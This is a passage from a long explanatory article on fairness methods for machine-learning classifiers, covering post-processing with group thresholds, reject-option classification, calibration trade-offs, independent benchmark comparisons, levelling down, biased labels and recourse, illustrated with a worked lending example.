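| Customer departure | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On two datasets, the group-blind method made the ratio slightly worse, and in the credit card data accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%. This is partly due to the covariance stand-in, so it doesn't show that every group-blind method would do as badly. The proof that separate thresholds are best assumes that the lender knows everyone's true chance of repaying, and it covers selection rates but not equal opportunity. It also doesn't address whether the law permits separate thresholds.

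Lipton and colleagues don't dispute that a group-blind model gives the same answer to any two applicants with the same features, whatever their group. They object that it reaches parity by changing how much those features count, and so penalises some of the people it is supposed to help. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that this can create harmful incentives. In the admissions case, the model favours applicants to subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to machine learning. A woman who wants to enter a male-dominated subfield is then worse off.

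Comparing outcomes can miss this kind of treatment. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the effects cancel out in the selection rates. Ferrara's test calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's prediction, then trains a second model to guess the person's group from those contributions. If the guesses are better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently.

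### Fairness in pretrained models

Developers have to adapt these methods to new kinds of model. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) develops a fairness penalty for gradient-boosted trees, which remain widely used on tabular data. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) found that there was still no standard way to train these networks with constraints.

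Tabular foundation models pose a different problem because their users don't train them. A bank gives such a model a table of past customers with their labels, and the model predicts the labels of new customers without further training. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) therefore build adversarial debiasing into the original training, which uses artificial datasets. For each dataset, they pick a random feature to serve as the protected attribute. One part of the model predicts the label and another predicts this attribute. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the second part's gradient before it reaches the rest of the model, which pushes the model to discard information about the attribute. The bank later marks which column is protected, and doesn't have to supply it for new customers.

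The evaluation of FairTFM covered 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys and 12 from other sources. Compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, FairTFM improved fairness metrics by 32–75% but was 2–11% less accurate. The most accurate ordinary foundation models were among the least fair.

FairTFM is group-blind in the sense that Lipton and colleagues criticise, because it uses the protected attribute of past customers but not new ones. Kenfack and colleagues want it to rely less on proxies, whereas the hiring model used hair length as a proxy to favour women. But gradient reversal doesn't distinguish an irrelevant proxy from one that also predicts repayment, so a bank could lose useful information along with the proxies.

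## Post-processing: changing decisions after training

Post-processing methods leave the trained model unchanged and change how a lender turns its scores into decisions. Most of them set a different threshold for each group. This is easy for demographic parity, because the lender can move the thresholds until it approves the same share of each group. Equalized odds is harder, because moving a threshold changes the true positive rate and the false positive rate together.

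### Error rates that both groups can reach

The standard method comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, in which Hardt, Price and Srebro also proposed equalized odds. They first work out which pairs of error rates the lender can achieve in each group. As the lender lowers its threshold, it approves more people who would repay and more who would default. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the group's ROC curve. In the lending example, the bands produce these points:

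| Lender approves | A: true positive rate | A: false positive rate | B: true positive rate | B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 57% | 18% | 36% | 7% |
| High and middle bands | 93% | 64% | 82% | 43% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lender can reach the points in between by approving some applicants at random. If it approves the high band and a random half of the middle band, its rates are halfway between those in the first two rows.

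Equalized odds requires a single pair of rates that the lender can achieve in both groups. Between the first two rows, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are related as follows:

Group A: TPR = 0.43 + 0.79 × FPR

Group B: TPR = 0.27 + 1.27 × FPR

These lines cross at a true positive rate of 68% and a false positive rate of 32%. To reach that point, the lender approves everyone in the high band, about 30% of A's middle band, and about 70% of B's.

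When scores are finely graded and the curves cross at a useful point, the lender can use two fixed thresholds instead of a lottery. With such scores, equal opportunity never requires a lottery, because only the true positive rates have to match.

### The linear programme

With more groups or bands, a computer can find the best rule by solving a linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear conditions. The unknowns here are the chances of approval in the low, middle and high bands of each group, written l, m and h. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses c units, the programme is

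minimise c × (defaulters approved) + (repayers refused)

subject to

(4l_A + 20m_A + 32h_A) / 56 = (8l_B + 20m_B + 16h_B) / 44

(16l_A + 20m_A + 8h_A) / 44 = (32l_B + 20m_B + 4h_B) / 56

with every l, m and h between 0 and 1. The first condition equalises the true positive rates and the second the false positive rates.

The linear programme in the original paper is for models that output only a yes or a no. Its four unknowns are the chances of final approval, in each group, for people the model accepted and for people it rejected. If this lender had discarded the scores and kept only its original decisions, the most accurate rule with equalized odds would be right 64% of the time, compared with 68% when it uses the bands.

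Cruz and Hardt (2023) studied 11,000 models in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They also added a linear programme for approximate equalized odds, which allows gaps up to a chosen limit.

### Who pays for equal error rates

With c = 1, the programme minimises the number of errors and gives the 68% and 32% solution. The lender's accuracy stays at 68%, but only because applicants in the middle band repay half the time, so an extra loan there is as likely to be right as wrong. Predictive parity is lost, as repayment among approved applicants falls from 80% in both groups to 73% in A and 63% in B. Applicants with a score of 50% now have a 30% chance of a loan in A and a 70% chance in B.

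The cost becomes visible when defaults are more expensive. If a default costs 1.5 times what a repayment earns, this solution reduces the lender's profit from 30 units to 20. Solving the programme again with c = 1.5 gives a different rule, which earns 24:

| Rule | A's high band approved | A's middle band approved | B's high band approved | B's middle band approved | True positive rate | False positive rate | Profit |
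|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | A 57%, B 36% | A 18%, B 7% | 30 |
| Equalized odds, fewest errors | 100% | 30% | 100% | 70% | 68% | 32% | 20 |
| Equalized odds, most profit | 80% | 0% | 100% | 21% | 46% | 15% | 24 |
| Equal opportunity, most profit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 57% | A 18%, B 23% | 25 |

Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that equalized odds moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can respond by collecting better data. In this example, reliable applicants in A also carry part of the burden, because their chance of a loan falls from 57% to 46% under the most profitable rule that satisfies equalized odds.

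Equal opportunity can help one group or hurt the other, depending on how much a default costs the lender. When a default costs 1.5 units, the lender does best by keeping its decisions for A unchanged and approving 46% of B's middle band. When a default costs two units, as in earlier sections, the lender does best by keeping its decisions for B unchanged and rejecting 36% of A's high band at random. Both rules satisfy equal opportunity. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also found cases where fairness constraints make certain subgroups significantly worse off.

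Allowing a small gap can avoid this. If a default costs 1.5 units and the lender accepts gaps of up to 10 percentage points in both error rates, it can approve all of A's high band and 24% of B's middle band, for a profit of 27.6, and nobody loses a loan. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes a method that lets the developer choose this trade-off after training and change it later without retraining the model. The method then finds each group's threshold by binary search.

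Hardt, Price and Srebro tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with borrowers divided into four racial groups. They imagined a lender that makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default, and compared its profits with the most it could earn by setting thresholds freely for each group:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
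| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because it has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose scores are least informative. The percentages are only illustrative, because "default" here meant falling behind on any account, which is much more common than defaulting on a new loan.

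### Reject-option classification

*Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same assumption as relabelling, that prejudice mainly affects borderline cases. For example, a biased admissions committee can reject a woman who barely qualifies more easily than an outstanding one. The method therefore changes only the model's least certain decisions.

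Let p be a person's estimated chance of a positive label. The developer picks a number θ between 0.5 and 1. People for whom the larger of p and 1 − p is at most θ fall in the critical region, where members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. The usual threshold of one half applies to people outside the region.

With θ = 0.6, the region covers scores from 40% to 60%, so the method amounts to a threshold of about 40% for the disadvantaged group and 60% for the other. Kamiran and colleagues also interpret θ as setting the relative weight of errors, so that wrongly refusing someone in the disadvantaged group counts as θ/(1 − θ), or 1.5, times as bad as wrongly approving them. For the other group, wrongful approvals count as 1.5 times as bad as wrongful refusals.

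In the lending example, this region is the middle band. The lender would approve all 40 of B's middle-band applicants and none of A's, which raises B's approval rate to 60% and leaves A's at 40%. The original 20-point gap now favours B. Real scores are usually fine-grained enough for a developer to find a θ that closes the gap. AIF360's *RejectOptionClassification* automates the search. By default it tries 100 thresholds and 50 widths for the region, and aims to keep the difference in selection rates within five percentage points.

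Kamiran and colleagues compared their methods with earlier ones at the point where selection rates differed by five percentage points. The best accuracy was 67% with earlier methods and 77% with theirs on data about crime in American communities. It rose from 78.1% to 79.2% on Dutch census data and from 84.5% to 84.8% on American census data.

Those accuracies measure agreement with labels that Kamiran and colleagues consider biased. They therefore also trained a model on the 1971 Dutch census and tested it on the 2001 census. The gap between men and women in the outcome fell by more than half between those years. Widening the critical region made the model more accurate until the gap in its predictions fell to about 20 points. This fits their view that the older labels reflected discrimination, but women's education and work also changed over those 30 years, and the correction would have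 helped for that reason too.

One variant sets aside cases on which several models disagree. Another compares each borderline person with the most similar people in the other group, and changes the decision only if those people fared differently. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe corrections within the region that also make decisions about similar people more consistent. But according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification*, the method can't address bias in the model's confident predictions. If an employer's records lead a model to give well-qualified women very low scores, those women fall outside the region and the method leaves their decisions unchanged.

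### How little room calibration leaves

Equalized odds and calibration conflict when base rates differ. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) works out when a developer can keep calibration and equalise just one kind of error. It defines error rates for scores instead of decisions. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of people who would default, and the generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 − score among people who would repay. In the lending example, these rates are 0.445 and 0.35 for A, and 0.35 and 0.445 for B.

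As in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, calibration fixes the ratio of the two rates at a value that depends on the group's base rate. If the lender equalises one rate across groups, the other must differ, unless predictions are perfect. Pleiss and colleagues prove more generally that imperfect calibrated scores can equalise only one weighted combination of the two rates.

Assuming that nobody can improve the scores of the worse-served group, the only way to equalise even one rate is to make the other group's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking a random share α of the better-served group and replacing each person's score with the group's base rate:

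α = (rate in the worse-served group − rate in the better-served group) / (rate if everyone in the better-served group got the base rate − rate in the better-served group)

Suppose better data reduced B's generalised false negative rate to 0.40. A's rate is 0.35, and would be 0.44 if everyone in A were given the group's base rate, 56%, as their score. Then α is 0.05/0.09, so the lender would have to replace the scores of about 56% of A's applicants with the base rate. The scores would remain calibrated, because 56% of the people given the base rate would repay. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors, but they doubt that people would accept consequential decisions made this way.

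Even this is impossible with the example's actual numbers, because B's rate of 0.445 is higher than the 0.44 that A would have if the lender discarded all of A's scores. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS, where matching the false positive rate of Black defendants would have required predictions for White defendants that were worse than giving them all the same score. The method worked for predicting high income, but equalising false negative rates between men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. In a test on heart disease, it needed to change little because the chosen combination of errors was already nearly equal between the two age groups, though they still faced different kinds of error.

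*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly reconciles calibration with equal error rates by requiring calibration of the scores and equal error rates in the decisions based on them. In the lending example, a credit bureau could run the 30% and 70% lotteries itself and report only two scores per group. In group A, the people it selects would get a score of 73% and the rest 37%. In group B, the scores would be 63% and 27%. Each score matches the actual repayment rate of the people who receive it. A lender that breaks even at 60% would approve everyone with a higher score, without looking at group membership, and its decisions would satisfy equalized odds. It would still earn only 20 units, because the bureau has withheld information.

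*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses randomised post-processing to equalise error rates, then removes the remaining conflict with predictive parity by changing the stakes of the decision. The method relies on people changing their behaviour in response, whereas the impossibility results treat behaviour as fixed.

### When post-processing is close to the best possible

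Post-processing uses only a person's score and group. If the score is the person's true chance of a positive label, given all their features and their group, the features contain no further information about the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro prove that post-processing can then find the best possible rule that satisfies equalized odds or equal opportunity.

The loss added by using an imperfect score is also limited. Let d be the largest difference between the error rates of the actual score and those of the ideal score, over all thresholds, groups and labels. If the loss from a single mistake is at most 1, post-processing the actual score gives an average loss at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best fair rule. If d is 0.02, the error rate is therefore at most 5.7 percentage points higher than the best fair rule's.

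In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case where post-processing fails badly. Half of all people have a positive label, group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and a single other feature matches it 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to group. A model trained to make the fewest mistakes will use group membership alone, approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Post-processing these decisions can equalise the error rates only by treating everybody alike, which is right half the time. A rule based on the feature alone would satisfy equalized odds and be right 90% of the time.

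The failure happens because the model reduced its information to a yes or no before the correction. A model that estimated probabilities would have used both group and feature. It would score people in the group with mostly negative labels at 32% or 1%, depending on the feature, and people in the other group at 99% or 68%. A threshold of 20% for the first group and 80% for the second would then recover the accurate rule. But Woodworth and colleagues show that probability estimates can also fail if the model is too simple, such as one that can use only one input. They conclude that developers generally need to consider fairness during training, and propose post-processing on fresh data afterward. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such failures in the tabular datasets they studied, probably because modern methods for such data produce scores close to the true probabilities.

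Even an optimal correction may be the wrong one. Hardt, Price and Srebro compare two invented cases. In one, the score combines an applicant's financial record with a bonus for belonging to a particular group. In the other, the score depends only on wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. They choose the numbers so that score, group and label have identical statistics in both cases, so post-processing makes the same adjustment. That adjustment removes profiling in the first case but works like affirmative action in the second, and telling the cases apart requires knowing what the features mean.

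### Satisfying several metrics approximately

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend the search over ROC curves to several metrics at once. Predictive parity compares ratios of the unknowns, so it can't go directly into a linear programme. Jiang and Dobriban make the condition linear by fixing a target for the share of selected people with positive labels, and they solve the programme for many different targets. They reach the resulting error rates by combining group thresholds with random changes to some decisions.

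They aimed for gaps of at most five percentage points on four metrics. The tests used COMPAS data with two groups and census income data with five:

| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | Income, before | Income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% | 79% | 69% |
| Gap in selection rates | 28 points | 5 points | 25 points | 5 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 27 points | 3 points | 24 points | 5 points |
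| Gap in false positive rates | 19 points | 5 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| Gap in positive labels among those selected | 7 points | 7 points | 23 points | 7 points |
| Gap in positive labels among those not selected | 3 points | 15 points | 8 points | 23 points |

When two groups have equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates, Chouldechova's identity fixes the ratio between their false positive rates. The gap in percentage points can still be small if both rates are low.

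The method did not try to control the metric in the last row, which got much worse. To control it too, Jiang and Dobriban had to drop two other metrics and allow gaps of 10 points, and accuracy on the income data fell from 78% to 57%. A better search would not have helped much, since a rule chosen with access to the test data was about as inaccurate.

They report that the method intervenes in about 6% of COMPAS decisions and 3% of income decisions. These figures count only the random changes made on top of the group thresholds. The total must be higher, because accuracy can't fall by 10 points unless at least 10% of decisions change.

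### What post-processing requires

A lender that uses group thresholds has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, not only during training, and the law may not permit separate thresholds. *CAFP* (2026) does not need group labels at decision time. It runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the two predictions. This can reduce a model's direct use of the protected attribute, but it would not change the decisions of the lender in the example, because that lender's model never used group membership.

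The lender also needs enough recent data with reliable labels to estimate each group's error rates. Group B has only 44 applicants who would repay, so an estimated true positive rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Woodworth and colleagues give a formula for a sample size large enough to distinguish a rule with no gap from one with a gap of 10 points or more. For 95% confidence and the group proportions in the example, it gives about 47,000 people, or about a million if the rarest combination of group and label made up only 1% of the population. These are cautious upper limits, but thresholds for small groups are unreliable because they rely on error rates estimated from too few people.

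Finally, whoever applies the method needs the authority to change thresholds but doesn't need access to the model. This makes post-processing attractive to public institutions that buy software from vendors. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain that vendors' contracts generally prohibit buyers from inspecting or changing the model, so adjusting its outputs is one of the few options left. In their test on records from a Canadian college, small marginalised groups remained poorly served. A buyer that receives probability scores can set new thresholds, but one that receives only yes-or-no decisions can do little more than reverse some of them at random.

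## What comparisons of the methods have found

A developer who controls the whole process can choose from all three families of methods. Papers that introduce a new method usually report that it improves on earlier ones, but independent comparisons give less consistent results. The largest independent comparison suggests that some of the reported improvements came from how researchers set up their tests.

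### Early benchmarks

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues ran several methods on the same five datasets, including the disparate impact remover and the penalty designed by Kamishima and colleagues. They split each dataset at random ten times, using two-thirds of the records for training and one-third for testing. Fairness scores varied a surprising amount from one split to the next, and no method was consistently best on accuracy or fairness.

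Small test sets probably explain part of the variation. The smallest dataset covers 118 firefighters seeking promotion, which leaves 39 people for testing. If 13 of them belong to one group, changing a single decision moves that group's selection rate by almost eight percentage points. Minor choices in preparing the data also mattered. Friedler and colleagues combined the disparate impact remover with one common type of model and found that accuracy was consistently higher when the data recorded race in two categories instead of several.

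Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 12 methods on eight prediction tasks. They counted these as 17 because they ran three of the methods with two or three different settings. They judged the results with four fairness metrics and 11 measures of predictive performance:

- Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases.
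- Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases.
- Fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of cases.
- The best method outperformed the others in only 30% of cases.

Fairness improved in 24% to 59% of cases, depending on the metric. On these tasks, a developer who picked a method without testing it had less than an even chance of significantly improving fairness.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put post-processing at a disadvantage in two ways.

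One problem is that researchers usually make post-processing equalise error rates exactly, while most other methods only narrow the gap. Suppose a default costs the lender in the example 1.5 units, and a rival method earns the lender 26 units while leaving a gap of 10 percentage points. Post-processing earns 27.6 units if it is allowed the same gap, but only 24 if it must satisfy equalized odds exactly, which makes the rival look more profitable.

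The other problem is that the methods being compared often start from different models. If a researcher compares fairness-trained decision trees with a post-processed logistic regression, the trees may win simply because they predict repayment better.

Cruz and Hardt deal with the second problem by "unprocessing" each fairness-trained model. They keep its scores but choose a new threshold for each group, aiming only for accuracy. The result shows how good the scores are once the fairness constraint no longer affects the decisions.

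For example, suppose a fairness-trained model is right 80% of the time with a gap of five points, and an ordinary model is right 81% of the time with a gap of 20 points. It isn't obvious which is better. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy only to 80.5%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and post-processing it to a five-point gap should work at least as well as the fairness training did. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy to 82%, the developer should post-process that model instead.

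Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each, and a medical survey with about 49,000 records. The protected attribute was race. They trained four kinds of model: gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They used each kind on its own and with every compatible method from a list of five:

- learned fair representations
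- a pre-processing method that removes correlations between the features and the protected attribute
- the mixture version of the reductions approach
- the grid-search version of the reductions approach
- FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to gradient-boosted trees.

This gave 20 combinations of learner and method. They trained 50 versions of each combination with different settings, or 1,000 models per experiment. There were 11 experiments, because they ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with two, so they trained 11,000 models in all. Each census experiment had four steps:

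1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the records.
2. Unprocess all of them using another 20% of the records, and pick the most accurate, whatever its fairness.
3. Post-process that one model to a range of permitted gaps, from zero up to the gap it had after unprocessing.
4. Compare these versions with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20% of the records.

In every experiment, the most accurate model, once post-processed, was at least as accurate as every other model at every size of gap in error rates between groups, within the margin of error. Choosing group thresholds for that one model would therefore have been enough to achieve any trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates that the other methods offered.

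Part of this result would hold without any experiments. If a fairness-trained model applies one threshold to everybody, a search over group thresholds includes that rule, so post-processing the model's own scores can't do worse on the data used for the search. The experiments were needed to find out whether one model, chosen only for its accuracy, could do as well as all the others.

Fairness training may still be useful. On three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, a fairness method had helped produce the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since the mixture version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient-boosted trees. They also cite research in which fairness constraints helped models learn from mislabelled data. The two pre-processing methods did poorly.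 Learned fair representations could produce small gaps, but with a large loss of accuracy.

The study covers only tabular data and only one fairness goal, equal error rates. It leaves out many methods, including reweighing and adversarial debiasing. In the two-group versions of two census tasks, the most accurate model already had a gap in error rates of less than one percentage point between groups, so there was almost nothing to correct. Group thresholds are also no help to a lender that is not allowed to use race in its decisions.

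Cruz and Hardt avoided two popular datasets, COMPAS and German credit, which Friedler and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had both used. They considered the COMPAS data too unreliable. The German credit data has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and its coding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately.

### Tests on language models, patients and images

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight conventional debiasing methods with eight that use a large language model. In the language-model methods, the model is given a description of each person in words, usually after some labelled examples, and makes a prediction. To make the predictions fairer, developers balance the examples across groups, change some of the labels, or search for a set of examples that gives fairer results.

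On six tasks from income, reoffending and credit data, the conventional methods did 48–60% better on average than language models on the fairness metrics, and were 11% more accurate. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The conventional methods also did better than the stronger language models that Li and colleagues tried, but this may not hold for the much more capable models available in late 2026. Training the language model on all the data, instead of showing it a few examples, narrowed the difference but gave it no significant advantage over conventional methods on any fairness metric.

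Earlier papers reported better results for language models, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers of people in each combination of group and label. Balancing a test set this way hides differences in base rates. In the lending example, it would reduce the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 16 without changing any decision rule. Li and colleagues found that balanced test sets made the language-model methods look 36–138% fairer, depending on the metric.

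These results support Cruz and Hardt's view that researchers should compare new methods with strong, simple ones under the same conditions. They don't test the claim about group thresholds, because the averages cover all eight conventional methods, only two of which were post-processing.

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, tested 12 methods, alone and in combination, with seven types of model. They began with synthetic medical data, building a particular kind of bias into each dataset to suit a particular method. Then they used real records of 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, to predict who would have a stroke within two years. They measured the equalized-odds gap across subgroups defined by both race and gender:

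| | Synthetic data: one method | Synthetic data: combinations | Stroke data: one method | Stroke data: combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in equalized-odds gap | −1.8 points | −3.3 points | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
| Average change in AUC | −0.001 | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.048 |

The methods generally worked when the data contained the bias they were designed for. On the stroke data, the gap narrowed in only 22.3% of runs that used a single method and 26.2% of runs that combined methods. The best combination, reweighing with an ensemble of models trained on group-balanced samples, reduced a random forest's gap from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points with almost no change in accuracy.

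Even without a fairness method, the gap varied widely between models. One type of gradient-boosted trees had an AUC of 0.826 and a gap of 36 points, while the random forest had an AUC of 0.824 and a gap of 6.3 points. Some of these gaps are probably unreliable. An ordinary decision tree had a gap of 100 points, meaning that among people with the same outcome, it flagged everyone in one subgroup and nobody in another. This is most likely when a subgroup contains very few people with that outcome.

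In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the test data always came from the same population as the training data. In the FairSelect study, Souligne and colleagues trained their models on patients from six US states in 2018 and 2019 and tested them on patients from five other states in 2020 and 2021. The stroke rate was 7% in the first population and 15% in the second, and the share of Black patients was 9% and 28%. Thresholds that equalise error rates in one population may not do so in another. FairSelect is not a direct test of Cruz and Hardt's claim, however, because its group thresholds balance the two kinds of error within each subgroup rather than equalising them across subgroups.

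Cruz and Hardt left images for future research. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared debiasing methods on seven image datasets, including faces and photographs of skin lesions. They first worked hard to find good settings for ordinary training, which served as the baseline. They then looked for methods that reduced the accuracy gap between groups without making the model worse than the baseline for any group.

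Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat the baseline. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, was an exception and often improved both fairness and accuracy. Large models that handle both images and text were more accurate on average but still performed unequally across groups, and making them bigger did little to reduce the inequality. Tan and colleagues found that some image methods had looked good only against a poorly trained baseline, the same flaw that Cruz and Hardt had found in research on tabular data. Tan and colleagues did not show that group thresholds are the best remedy for images.

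### Levelling down

A fairness metric based on the difference between groups gives the same perfect score to a model that detects 90% of cancers in both groups and to one that detects 50% in both. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this approach "strict egalitarianism by default" because it measures only equality. They argue that it encourages levelling down, which means harming the better-served group without helping the other.

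In the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in the section on in-processing, adversarial debiasing nearly closed the gap in false negative rates between men and women. But the model correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men and only two more high-earning women.

Nobody's income depended on the prediction in that experiment, but the same pattern in medicine would lead to deaths. Suppose a screening model finds 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 70 of 100 in another. Lowering the first figure to 70 would close the gap by missing 20 more cancers. If the clinic has a fixed number of scans, however, taking some from one group frees them for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that don't make gains possible elsewhere.

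Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers rarely measure or report what they would need to justify levelling down, whether on the grounds that equality matters for its own sake or that it leads to wider social benefits. They also point out that many theories of justice don't support levelling down. Prioritarians give extra weight to helping the worst off, and sufficientarians want everybody to have enough. Harming one group for no one's benefit serves neither aim.

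Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which require an acceptable level of performance for every group instead of equal performance. For example, a regulator could require lenders to approve at least half of the people in each group who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) ≥ 0.5 for every group g

When a default costs the lender in the example two units, it achieves equal opportunity most profitably by refusing about 15 of A's high-band applicants whom it would otherwise approve, which cuts its profit from 24 units to 18.2. The minimum rate instead requires the lender to approve 12 more people from B's middle band, which raises B's true positive rate from 36% to 50% and leaves a similar profit of 18 units. It has no effect on A, where the lender already approves 57% of those who would repay, so a gap of seven points remains. Six of the 12 new borrowers will default,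 which may harm them.

Someone has to choose the minimum, and a high one may be expensive to meet. Tan and colleagues' rule that no group may do worse than under the baseline avoids that choice, but it treats the baseline as fair. If an employer with 60 interview slots has been favouring one group, any correction must take interviews away from that group, and a strict version of the rule would prevent this.

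### When the test labels are biased

All of these benchmarks compare predictions with recorded labels, so if the labels reflect prejudice, the fairness score can be wrong, and researchers usually can't tell by how much.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues avoided this problem by using data from an audit study of age discrimination. David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The applicants for each job had comparable skills and experience, but their ages were about 30, 50 or 65. Compared with the youngest applicants, callbacks were 18% lower for the middle group and 35% lower for the oldest. Because the résumés were comparable, callback rates should have been equal if employers had ignored age.

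Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups and trained models to predict who would get a callback. They measured unfairness as the gap in false positive rates, where a false positive is an applicant whom the model selects but the employer did not call back. Biased labels can distort this measure. In their example, a model selects 30 of 100 younger applicants without callbacks and 20 of 100 older ones, a gap of 10 points. If 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them, correcting their labels raises the younger group's false positive rate to 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. If 20 of the older applicants without callbacks should have had one, and the model selected 15 of them, correcting their labels lowers the older group's rate to 5 out of 80, or about 6%. The gap grows to 31 points, although the model's decisions are the same.

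To repair the real labels, Sariola and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback. They used these estimates to choose which labels to change, removing callbacks from younger applicants and giving them to older ones until both groups had the same rate. They compared this with a common pre-processing method, which deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until the callback rates are equal. The results for a random forest were as follows, with positive numbers meaning a disadvantage for older applicants:

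| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | +1.7 points |

Deletion seemed to have overcorrected and put younger applicants at a disadvantage when judged by the original labels, but older applicants were still at a disadvantage when judged by the repaired ones. The remaining gap was 9.5 points for a neural network, which the paper's abstract gives as "≈ 10%". When Sariola and colleagues resampled the data to double the discrimination, the random forest's gap after deletion was −3.8 points with the original labels and +13.3 with the repaired ones.

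The audit is strong evidence that the labels were biased overall, but it can't show which individual decisions were due to age, so the exact gaps depend on how Sariola and colleagues chose the labels to change. Their procedure, as printed, gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least. This is the opposite of what their explanation implies and may be a misprint. The last row of the table also makes their method look better than it is, because they used the same technique to repair both the training and the test labels. The models also predicted poorly, with AUCs below 0.6.

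The problem affects some benchmarks more than others. The census labels Cruz and Hardt used record facts such as whether someone has a job, though discrimination may have influenced those facts. The COMPAS labels have the weaknesses of arrest records described earlier.

A model can also get a good fairness score because it can't tell candidates apart. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms that employers can use to screen résumés. Several that appeared relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. If a tool gives every candidate roughly the same rating, its ratings will be similar across groups.

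### Whether rejected people can change the outcome

Equal approval rates don't measure how close people who were rejected came to approval. Rejected applicants in one group may have narrowly missed the threshold, while those in another would need a much higher income or a longer credit history. Researchers call the changes that would reverse a decision "recourse".

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested whether pre-processing makes recourse more equal. They used five datasets, four on credit and one on income, with three types of model. For samples of rejected people, they generated 3,357 altered records that the model would approve. They measured how much each person's record would have to change in total, how many features would have to change, and how far above the threshold the new record would score. They counted a gap between groups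 only if it was against the disadvantaged group.

Reweighing made predictions more equal in several cases. In data on home-equity credit, a logistic regression had approved creditworthy people with short credit histories 1.33 times as often as those with long histories, and reweighing brought the ratio to 1.00. But across all the datasets, reweighing increased the average gap in the distance people would have to move, from 0.0076 to 0.0121 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. Uniform resampling increased it to 0.0125. These differences between methods were statistically significant, though the gaps were small.

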